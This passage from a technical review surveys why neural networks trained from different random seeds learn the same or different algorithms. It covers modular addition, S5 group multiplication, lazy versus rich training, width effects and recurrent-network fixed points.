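The runs without circular embeddings remain largely unexplained. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem by noting that a plot of two embedding directions looks like a circle when the directions share a frequency and like a looping curve when they don't. Their example, a network trained on addition modulo 91, shows this. But Zhong and colleagues' circularity score rates each direction separately, so two pure waves of different frequencies would pass. A network fails only if individual directions are not clean waves. That might happen for harmless reasons, such as the analysis mixing two circles of similar size, but McCracken and colleagues don't show that this accounts for the two-thirds of one-layer runs and around nine-tenths of deeper ones that fail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't report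 how many of their runs would pass.

The broadest version of the claim is that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. If a and b are each positions on a circle, together they are a point on a torus, and their sum is a point on a circle. Modular addition is that map, so any correct network that places its numbers on circles has to compute it. As with the coarse interpretations that Sun and Toneva warn about, agreement at this level leaves the intermediate steps largely unspecified. The account can still be useful. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* starts from it and correctly predicts that efficient attacks on such networks target the frequencies they use, though one would expect the same from either Clock or Pizza.

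*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a short abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes the more modest claim that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores. This fits the evidence better than the claim that Clock never occurs, and it allows that attention may change the balance between the two.

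The balance also varies between runs of the same architecture. On the original two measures, full-attention networks were spread widely between two extremes, the adding network and the concatenating network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute a run's position to how well its frequencies complement each other and how far its neurons move off the a = b diagonal, neither of which the architecture fixes in advance.

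## Random starting weights: which parts of a shared algorithm each run picks

Runs with the same architecture, task and settings can still end up with different components of one algorithm. In addition modulo 59, for example, runs can use circles of different frequencies because no frequency is better than the rest. If we rename every number as twice itself, modulo 59, in both the inputs and answers of a trained network, it still adds correctly, because a + b = c implies 2a + 2b = 2c. But a circle that had frequency 2 now has frequency 1. Renaming by other multiples can turn any frequency into any other.

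The starting weights don't favour any frequency either. They are independent random draws, so a renamed set of starting weights is as likely as the original, and the same goes for a random choice of training examples. Averaged over seeds, every frequency is equally likely to end up in the trained network. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that symmetries such as a + b = b + a push networks towards circular embeddings. That would explain why circles form, but not why a particular run learns some circles rather than others.

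A modulus of 59 has 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give the same circle in opposite directions. A network that uses five of them could use any of 118,755 sets. If all sets were equally likely, two runs would have a 1 in 118,755 chance of matching exactly, and about 36% of pairs would have no frequency in common. Training may prefer sets whose frequencies complement each other, so exact matches could be more common. But renaming the numbers turns each set of five into 28 others that are just as likely, so the chance of an exact match can't exceed 1 in 29. Two such runs would nearly always use different sets of frequencies, even if they followed the same procedure step by step.

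### From addition to shuffles

Addition modulo 59 is a *group*, a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, S5, where the order of two shuffles can change the result.

A *group representation* assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. (The word here does not mean a network's pattern of internal activity.) For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is a separate group representation. The simplest useful one for S5 is the *sign*, a single number that is +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The *standard* representation uses 4×4 matrices, and multiplying these by the sign gives a third, *sign-standard*. The remaining basic building blocks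 are two representations with 5×5 matrices, one with 6×6 matrices, and a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything.

In the scheme that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the diagonal. This sum is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the sum equals 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock score.

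They tested this on seven groups, including addition modulo 113 and shuffles of five and six objects. For each group they trained four plain networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers. In the S5 network they studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. The components differed from seed to seed:

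| Seed | Transformer, addition mod 113 | Plain network, addition mod 113 | Transformer, S5 | Plain network, S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 13 frequencies | sign, sign-standard | sign, standard, sign-standard, one 5×5 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 11 frequencies | sign, sign-standard | sign, standard |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 15 frequencies | sign, standard | sign, standard, the other 5×5 |
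| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 10 frequencies | sign, standard | sign, standard |

Only one of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113 appeared in two of the four transformers. Architecture clearly affected the number of components, with the transformers using far fewer despite having more weights. Changing the hidden width of the plain S5 networks between 32 and 256 did not noticeably change which group representations they learned.

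S5 differs from modular addition because no renaming of the shuffles turns the standard representation into sign-standard, so training can produce one more often than the other. Over 50 seeds of the plain network, sign and standard were the most common, sign-standard and the two 5×5 representations appeared less often, and the 6×6 one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues had expected representations with small matrices to be more common, but found only a loose tendency that way. They couldn't explain why standard was more common than sign-standard, which has matrices of the same size and gives better performance for a fixed total weight.

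### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same plain network on S5 and S6 but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the one-number sign representation.

Their account uses *subgroups*, which are smaller groups inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave card 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a *coset*, such as the shuffles that move card 1 to position 5. A network needs very little arithmetic to check whether two shuffles combine to give a member of this coset. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position m, and the second moves whatever is in position n to position 5. Card 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when m = n. A neuron can give the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtract the value for n from the value for m,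 which gives zero only if m = n.

ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, card 1 is not in position 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle. They are an exact version of the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues later described for modular addition.

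The evidence came from 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6. For more than 99% of the neurons, knowing the coset of some subgroup narrowed down the neuron's input, usually almost to a single value. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account implies this drop, because one neuron with an absolute value can compute what both ReLU neurons compute together.

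The two accounts can differ on whether runs have diverged. For one type of subgroup, with ten elements, Stander and colleagues found that some runs built the neurons from one 5×5 representation and other runs from a second. Chughtai and colleagues would count these as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues count them as the same circuit because they behave identically.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but not how the neurons work together. Both descriptions left out a small set of vectors that each shuffle's matrix only rearranges. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For shuffles of four objects, they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's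 input weights fit both earlier descriptions if and only if the weights come from such a set.

A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in its set. The smallest set for the standard representation has five vectors, so its circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The smallest set for sign-standard has ten, so its circuit needs at least 100 of the 128 neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' networks. This would explain why standard was more common. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set matches the order of how often they appeared across the 50 seeds, while ranking them by matrix size does not. This explanation came after the results were known, but it means that part of what looked arbitrary in S5 follows from the task and the architecture.

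Wu and colleagues also tested the accounts with *compact proofs*. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, without trying every input. A more complete explanation should give a higher guarantee in less time. Using their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5 and took about a third as long as checking every input. Using the coset explanation, it never guaranteed an accuracy above zero.

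A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, and here it seems more informative than changing the network and observing the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, the results were in the same direction as before.

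Forty-five of the 100 networks lacked a good guarantee and, on inspection, had either an incomplete circuit or neurons that did not fit together as the explanation requires. Networks with badly fitting neurons had higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably stopped at an inferior solution. Wu and colleagues suspect that the incomplete circuits approximate a sum, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. Runs with identical settings therefore differed both in which components they used and in how complete those components were.

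### Forecasting the choice from the starting weights

The renaming argument proves that nobody can predict a network's frequencies from the settings alone. It might still be possible to predict them from the starting weights, because any particular set of random weights contains some frequencies more strongly than others. Repeating the run with the same seed trivially predicts the frequencies, but a useful forecast would need only a quick measurement at the start.

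Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for one in networks trained on addition modulo 59. If $E_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$, the strength of frequency $k$, which they call its *signal*, is

$$\lVert F_k\rVert^2,\qquad F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{58} e^{-2\pi i kn/59}\,E_n.$$

All 29 frequencies have similar signals in random embeddings, and training shrinks all but three to five of them almost to nothing. Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten sets of starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived.

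When they then raised one frequency's initial signal far above the others, that frequency almost always survived, and when they lowered it far below the others, it rarely did. The initial signal therefore affects survival rather than merely correlating with it. But when the signals had their natural, similar sizes, a strong initial signal did not guarantee survival. Runs that started from the same embeddings could keep different frequencies, so the other starting weights or the training examples also affected the result.

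A signal's rate of change in the first few steps provides some of this extra information. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each frequency's initial signal and its rate of change at step 4, and it separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting non-survival would be 86% accurate. Ding and colleagues don't report the proportion of survivors in the classifier's data, so it is hard to tell how much the classifier improves on that baseline.

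Predicting which frequencies a network will use is difficult partly because the frequencies affect each other. No network ended up with a single circle, even when Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the starting embeddings, because others grew back from zero. When they kept only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network solved the task with those two. When they kept two random frequencies, the network had trouble solving it until at least three circles had formed. The two strongest frequencies may have worked well together, although frequencies that end up strongest also tend to start out stronger. A set of linear equations closely reproduced the signals over the first 1,000 steps. In these equations, some pairs of frequencies help each other grow and others hold each other back. Ding and colleagues fitted the equations to finished runs,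 so the equations describe how the frequencies competed but don't predict which ones will win.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, obtained a sharper result by looking at single neurons. They studied a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all frequencies and ends with one. For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the strength of the frequency in the incoming and outgoing weights, and let $D$ be the mismatch between the outgoing phase and twice the incoming phase. Early in training, for a modulus $p$,

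$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

A frequency grows fastest when its phases match and it is already strong, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. The phase mismatch also shrinks over time, and it shrinks faster for stronger frequencies. He and colleagues call this a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and mismatch. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch wins. The proof requires very small starting weights, training on every possible pair, and a squaring function in place of ReLU. Under those conditions, the frequency each neuron will end up with can be predicted from the starting weights.

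The same lottery makes the network as a whole more predictable. He and colleagues' main experiments used ReLU, 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, which has only 11 frequencies. With about 47 neurons for each frequency, all 11 appeared. If each neuron drew its frequency independently, the chance of any frequency being missing would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Two runs would therefore have the same set of frequencies and differ mainly in which neurons have each frequency, and reordering the neurons removes much of that difference.

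So the seed does not always affect which frequencies a network keeps, because some networks keep all of them. McCracken and colleagues' networks without learned embeddings also did this, since half the modulus is the total number of frequencies available. He and colleagues' small modulus probably doesn't explain why their networks kept every frequency, since the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* relied on only a few of the 15 available at a modulus of 31. Ding and colleagues found that larger embeddings preserved more circles and that stronger weight decay generally left fewer. These settings affect how many frequencies a run keeps, but they can't be used to predict which ones unless it keeps them all.

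## Initialization scale and width: how much of the starting point survives training

Ding and colleagues could partly predict a network's frequencies from its starting embeddings, so part of the starting point survives training. How much survives depends on the *initialization scale*, which is the size of the starting weights or output, and on the *width*, which is the number of units in each layer. Large starting weights tend to leave a network's internal features almost as random as they began. When the starting weights are small, training reshapes the features to suit the task, and different runs can then reach the same solution. Extra width instead makes the random starts themselves more alike.

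### Lazy and rich training

Very small changes to a network's weights change its output almost in proportion. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how strongly the output for input $x$ responds to each weight. As long as the approximation holds, its entries act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each feature contributes. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training *lazy* when the approximation stays accurate throughout training. In *rich* training, the features themselves change.

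The *tangent kernel* summarises those features:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

The kernel measures how much a small training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. If two photographs have a large kernel value, learning the label of one moves the output for the other in the same direction. In lazy training the kernel keeps its starting value, so the architecture and the random starting weights determine how the network generalises from one input to another. In rich training the kernel adapts to the data.

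Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any model trains lazily if one multiplies its output by a large enough number α. Suppose training must raise the output for some input by 1. With α = 1,000, the unscaled network only has to rise by 0.001, so the weights move about a thousandth as far and the gradients hardly change. For squared error, training is lazy when

$$\kappa=\frac{\lVert \alpha f_0-y\rVert}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\lVert D^2f_0\rVert}{\lVert Df_0\rVert^2}\ll 1,$$

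where $f_0$ is the unscaled starting output, $y$ the target, and $Df_0$ and $D^2f_0$ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. As α grows, κ shrinks like 1/α, provided that the starting output doesn't grow too. Chizat and colleagues prevented that by subtracting the starting output, or by pairing each unit with a twin of opposite sign so that the two cancel.

Larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α. In a ReLU network with three layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight.

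Lazy training usually lowers accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Compared with ordinary training, setting α to ten million lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found that standard starting weights put their networks just outside the lazy regime. A network with 5,000 hidden units fitted all its training images of handwritten digits at every scale they tried, but its test error rose from about 1.4% at up to twice the standard scale to about 2.4% at fifty times the standard scale or more.

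The regime also limits which algorithms a run can learn. When trained to judge whether two symbols are the same, rich networks develop hidden units whose weights for the two symbols point in the same or opposite directions. According to *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), lazy networks cannot form this structure because their hidden weights stay close to where they started. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a similar split on a continuous version of XOR. Rich networks learned low-dimensional representations that ignored irrelevant inputs, while lazy ones kept the high-dimensional representations from their starting weights. Only the rich networks answered correctly in a region left out of the training data.

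### A network with two weights

Woodworth and colleagues solved one family of networks exactly, and its two-weight member is small enough to follow by hand. The output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, but training doesn't adjust $w_1$ and $w_2$ directly. It adjusts $u_i$ and $v_i$, with

$$w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2.$$

Both $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at $a_i$, so the network initially outputs 0 for any $a_1$ and $a_2$. Different values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can represent different seeds.

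Now train on one example, using half the squared error and infinitely small steps (*gradient flow*). If $r=y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2$ is the remaining error,

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=2x_i r\,u_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=-2x_i r\,v_i.$$

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so both follow exponential curves. Writing $s$ for the error accumulated so far, $s=\int r\,dt$, gives $u_i=a_i\exp(2x_is)$ and $v_i=a_i\exp(-2x_is)$, and therefore

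$$w_i=2a_i^2\sinh(4x_is).$$

Training ends when $s$ is large enough for the output to equal $y$.

For the training example $x=(1,2)$, $y=2$, any weights with $w_1+2w_2=2$ fit perfectly. Two runs start with different ratios of the squared initial values $a_1^2$ and $a_2^2$, 3:1 in the first run and 1:3 in the second.

If the starting weights are large, a small $s$ is enough. For small $z$, $\sinh z$ is close to $z$, so $w_i\approx 8a_i^2x_is$. The ratio of $w_1$ to $w_2$ is then 3:2 in the first run and 1:6 in the second, and the runs end at about (0.86, 0.57) and (0.15, 0.92).

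If the starting weights are tiny, $s$ has to become large, and $\sinh z$ is then close to half of $\exp z$. This gives $w_i\approx a_i^2\exp(4x_is)$. The exponent for $w_2$ is twice the exponent for $w_1$, so $w_2$ outgrows $w_1$ even when $w_1$ has a threefold head start. Both runs approach (0, 1).

| Smaller squared start | End point from 3:1 | End point from 1:3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.86, 0.57) | (0.15, 0.92) |
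| 1 | (0.85, 0.57) | (0.15, 0.92) |
| 0.01 | (0.28, 0.86) | (0.06, 0.97) |
| 0.0001 | (0.03, 0.99) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| 0.000001 | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |

Every run in the table has zero training error, but their outputs for the input (1, 0) are not all the same. With large starting weights, one run outputs 0.86 and the other 0.15, while with tiny starting weights both output values close to 0.

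Woodworth and colleagues proved the general rule for any number of weights and examples. Large starting weights lead to the solution that fits the data with the smallest $\sum_i w_i^2/a_i^2$, which depends on the start. This dependence disappears when the starting weights are vanishingly small, because they lead to the solution with the smallest $\sum_i|w_i|$. In the example, this second sum is 1 for (0, 1) and 2 for (2, 0).

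The same pattern appeared in a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units trained to fit a curve through a few points. With small starting weights, the network joined the points with straight lines. With large ones, it fit smooth curves whose shape changed with the relative size of the two layers' starting weights.

### When small starting weights are not enough

With $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1$ instead, the factor $\sinh(4x_is)$ is the same for both weights, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ keep the ratio of their squared starting values. One run ends at (0.75, 0.25) and the other at (0.25, 0.75), at any initialization scale.

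Nothing in this task favours one of these solutions over another, because every pair of non-negative weights that fits has $|w_1|+|w_2|=1$. Rich training erases the effect of the starting point only when the task and the training method favour a single solution. Modular addition likewise doesn't favour circles of one frequency over those of another, so smaller starting weights alone can't make runs with different seeds learn the same frequencies.

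Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, worked out which of several tied solutions training reaches when all the starting weights are equal and tiny. Two-layer networks reach the solution with the highest entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread one. Deeper networks maximise a different measure of spread, so depth can change the result even when the starting weights don't vary.

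Near-ties cause almost the same problem in practice. With $x=(1,1.1)$ and $y=1.1$, the task slightly favours (0, 1). In the run that starts at 3:1, the smaller squared starting value must be around 10⁻²⁷ for $w_1$ to fall to 0.01, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for $x=(1,2)$. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems need exponentially small starting weights, and they suggest that this may prevent experiments from reaching the truly rich limit.

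An extra layer can also preserve the influence of the start. Suppose each $w_i$ is a product of three weights that all begin at $a_i$. If $z_i$ is their shared value, then $dz_i/dt=x_ir\,z_i^2$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{z_i}=\frac{1}{a_i}-x_is.$$

The weight stays tiny until $s$ gets close to $1/(a_ix_i)$, then grows rapidly. In the earlier case with $x=(1,2)$ and $y=2$, if $a_1$ is three times $a_2$, the first product grows rapidly when $s$ is near $1/(3a_2)$, before the second would at $1/(2a_2)$. The first product fits the example on its own, so the run ends at (2, 0). If $a_2$ is three times $a_1$ instead, the run ends at (0, 1). Making all the starting weights a million times smaller delays the rapid growth but doesn't change which product fits the example.

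With two layers, the take-off time is about $\ln(1/a_i^2)/(4x_i)$. A threefold advantage in the squared starting weight $a_i^2$ reduces the logarithm by only $\ln 3$. The logarithm keeps growing as the initialization scale shrinks, so this advantage eventually stops mattering. With three layers, a threefold advantage in the starting weight cuts the take-off time to a third at any scale.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a general version for networks of this kind with three or more layers. When the starting weights are vanishingly small, training minimises a weighted sum of the $|w_i|$, and the relative sizes of the starting weights set the weighting. Woodworth and colleagues had found an unweighted sum for deeper networks too, but they had started every weight at the same size. These linear networks are too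 simple to give exact predictions for transformers, but they refute the general claim that small enough starting weights remove the seed's influence on the trained network.

### Why very wide networks start out alike

Each unit in a layer starts with its own random draw from the same distribution. The initial tangent kernel is a sum over these units, so when there are thousands of them, it is nearly the same for every seed. Training therefore changes the outputs of two very wide networks with the same architecture in almost the same way.

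Their starting outputs can still differ. Under standard scaling, the outgoing weights of a layer with $m$ units have a typical size of $1/\sqrt m$. The output adds up $m$ random terms, some positive and some negative, and these cancel just enough for the total to keep the same typical size at any width. Each seed therefore gives a different random starting function $f_0$, and lazy training doesn't fully remove it. If the network fits its training inputs $X$ exactly under squared error, its final function in the lazy limit is

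$$f(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is zero on the training inputs, but elsewhere it can be about as large as $f_0$ was. So infinitely wide lazy runs can share a kernel, agree on every training example and still disagree on new inputs. Averaging the outputs of many runs removes the disagreement, as does initializing with $f_0=0$.

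In their matrix completion experiments, Woodworth and colleagues showed a network 60 of the 100 entries in a 10×10 table and had it fill in the rest. In the lazy regime, training left the 40 hidden entries at their random starting values.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy. If that held for the BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, part of their disagreement on swapped sentences could come from the random starting weights of the final layer. But the order of the training examples also differed between those runs, and that could explain the disagreement instead.

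### Width also changes the regime

Under standard scaling, wider networks train more lazily. If $m$ units have outgoing weights of size $1/\sqrt m$, together they can change the output by 1 when each changes its activity by only about $1/\sqrt m$. At infinite width, the hidden features don't change at all, yet the network still fits its data.

Woodworth and colleagues related the training regime, rich or lazy, to the size of the starting output, σ, multiplied by the square root of the width. In their matrix experiments, training was rich when this product was far below 1 and lazy when it was far above 1. If the width increases a hundredfold, the starting output must therefore be ten times smaller to keep training in the same regime.

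Scaling the outgoing weights by $1/m$ avoids the problem. Each unit then has to change by a fixed amount however many units there are, so features keep changing in the infinite-width limit. The starting output also shrinks to zero, which removes the leftover $f_0$. *Maximal update parameterization* extends this idea to networks of any depth by setting each layer's starting weight size and learning rate. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists can describe such a limit by how the whole population of units evolves, without following any single unit. In this limit, the network is rich and its training no longer depends on the particular random draw.

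Simply widening networks therefore makes both their random starts more alike and their training lazier. Lazy networks can look as if they have converged without having learned any features. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) explains that in the lazy limit of infinite width, the similarity matrices of the hidden layers stay fixed throughout training. Two such networks would have a CKA of nearly 1 after training because they had a CKA of nearly 1 before it. Researchers can check for this by also measuring untrained networks, or by rescaling the output so that training stays equally rich at every width.

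### Do wider networks agree more?

Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018, before most of this theory was developed, that wider image classifiers trained from different seeds had more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues reported the same in 2019 using CKA.

Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, compared weights instead. They reordered the units of one trained network to match another, then measured the loss at weights partway between the two. A rise in loss, called a *barrier*, suggests that the networks reached different solutions. After reordering, only the narrow fully connected networks still had a barrier, and a better reordering might have removed it. In convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, a barrier usually remained even at large widths, and it grew with the learning rate.

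Part of the agreement between the fully connected networks existed before training. Benzing and colleagues took the reordering of neurons they had found after training, applied it to the untrained weights and averaged the two untrained networks. The averaged network classified images well above chance. The same procedure did not work for convolutional networks.

Later work varied the width while keeping the networks in the rich regime. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that sufficiently wide networks had the same loss curves early in training and made the same predictions on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, this agreement lasted throughout training. On harder tasks, including ImageNet and language modelling, the differences between widths grew as training went on.

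Some of the difference came from variance between seeds, which fell in inverse proportion to width. Averaging several networks removed this part. But an average of narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network, so narrow runs also shared an error that comparing seeds would not reveal. Close agreement among runs of one width therefore doesn't guarantee that a wider network would learn the same function.

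More recent evidence points the same way, though on small tasks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained 20 seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane by their angle. The wider networks had more similar output probabilities and representations. The study excluded runs with accuracy below 90%, so failed runs can't explain the trend. Under standard scaling, however, the wider networks would also have trained more lazily, which could account for some of the trend. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also found more agreement in larger networks, whereas richer training made the dynamics agree more and the weights less.

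Networks that compute the same function need not have similar representations. Theiss and colleagues proved that a wide range of similarity scores is possible for a single function. For ten linearly independent inputs, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to allow this range. If wide networks end up with similar representations despite the very large set of alternatives, the cause must be training or the shared statistics of their starting weights.

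### Discrete choices between algorithms

The tied example, $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1$, shows that width can reduce variation across seeds without making training erase any of the starting point's influence. Suppose each input has $k$ hidden units, each with a random incoming weight and a random outgoing weight drawn from the same normal distribution, and let $w_i$ be the sum of their products for input $i$. If the initial weights are tiny, the standard deviation of the trained $w_1$ across seeds is $1/(2\sqrt{k+1})$, which is 0.35 for one unit, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.005 for ten thousand.

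With one unit per input, about 41% of runs end with $w_1$ within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so they rely almost entirely on one input. With ten thousand units per input, almost every run uses both inputs equally. The wide runs converge on a mixture that few narrow runs learn. Similarly, in He and colleagues' modular addition networks, 512 neurons were enough for every run to keep all 11 frequencies.

Adding a third layer changes the outcome. If each unit multiplies three weights and the starting weights are small enough for the width, the first unit to grow rapidly fits the example alone. The run ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability one half, whether there are ten units or ten million. Width reduces variation when training averages over many units, but it may not when a small early lead determines the result.

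Measuring variance in the outputs can also fail to show that runs learned different algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Removing the second attention layer from a successful network either left its accuracy at 100% or reduced it to about zero.

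In *single-stage* networks, which didn't need the second layer, the first layer picks out several candidates for the next number, and later parts of the network seem to choose among them. In *two-stage* networks, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit on where to look. Both kinds sort lists of the training length almost perfectly, but only the two-stage networks can sort much longer lists, where neighbouring numbers tend to be closer together.

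With both layers at a starting scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 seeds became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all 100 two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 made all 100 single-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, little training signal remains for the second. In four-layer transformers with equal scales, none of 50 seeds relied on the first attention layer alone. Halving the starting scale of the other three layers raised that number to 14.

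Changing both layers' scales together had a less orderly effect. Very large starting weights made nearly every run single-stage, and at intermediate scales the more common algorithm switched back and forth. According to the main discussion, very small starting weights split the runs about evenly, but according to a figure caption, nearly all runs outside a narrow range were single-stage. An even split would be the opposite of the result for $x=(1,2)$, where very small starting weights made the runs converge. Since the data never varied, the starting weights would still have determined each run's algorithm, but their overall size would no longer have favoured either one.

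Width also changed which algorithm the networks tended to learn. Gatmiry and colleagues varied the *embedding dimension*, the number of values the network uses to represent each number in the list, and compared 70 successful seeds at each setting. Every network was two-stage at 32 and none was at 80, with an even split between 60 and 62. The researchers suggest that a wider network can distinguish neighbouring numbers with smaller weights, which makes the single-stage solution easier to reach from a small initialization. Widening a network from 32 to 60 therefore makes its runs diverge, and widening it further makes them converge again on the single-stage algorithm, which fails on longer lists.

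## Task difficulty and three other factors, tested in recurrent networks

Most of the experiments so far kept the task fixed and varied the architecture, the seed or the starting weights. The task could also affect how far runs diverge, because a hard task may rule out solutions that an easy one allows. The most thorough tests of this idea used recurrent networks. At step $t$ of a sequence, a standard recurrent network combines the new input $x_t$ with its previous hidden activity:

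$$h_t=\tanh(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b).$$

A recurrent network computes its output from its hidden activity $h_t$. The weights are the same at every step, so an earlier input can affect the output only if the hidden activity still carries information about that input.

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the same tasks they give to animals, and use the trained networks as hypotheses about how the brain does those tasks. If another seed would have produced a different mechanism, a resemblance between one network and brain recordings is hard to interpret. A mechanism that appears in every run is a better candidate for how the brain does the task, since the task itself seems to favour it.

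### Shared fixed points and separate strategies

Early evidence showed both convergence and divergence. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of settings. In one task, the three-bit flip-flop, three input channels occasionally deliver a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep outputting the latest pulse on each channel. The networks stored each of the eight possible outputs as a *stable fixed point*, a pattern of activity that persists without input and attracts nearby patterns. Unstable fixed points between them directed activity from one stored output to another.

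The researchers drew each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and possible transitions as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures, even though the geometry of the activity differed. But the comparison left out the less than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so it may understate how often runs diverged.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found distinct strategies on three other tasks, using 400 networks for each. In *interval reproduction*, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks time both intervals with the same path of activity, and the second pulse returns them to an earlier point on it. If the second pulse never comes, these networks reach the end of the path and produce an output anyway. Other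 networks use separate paths for the two intervals, and in some of them the activity keeps cycling until the second pulse arrives.

Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks on this task. The networks had four different widths, from 20 to 50 units, and Turner and colleagues left the effect of width for later work. Width did not vary in their smallest example, a network of two neurons and four weights. They trained it from 10,000 random starts to move its activity from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some runs created a stable fixed point near the target, and others created a repeating cycle near it. In a third group, the activity passed through the target and then faded to zero.

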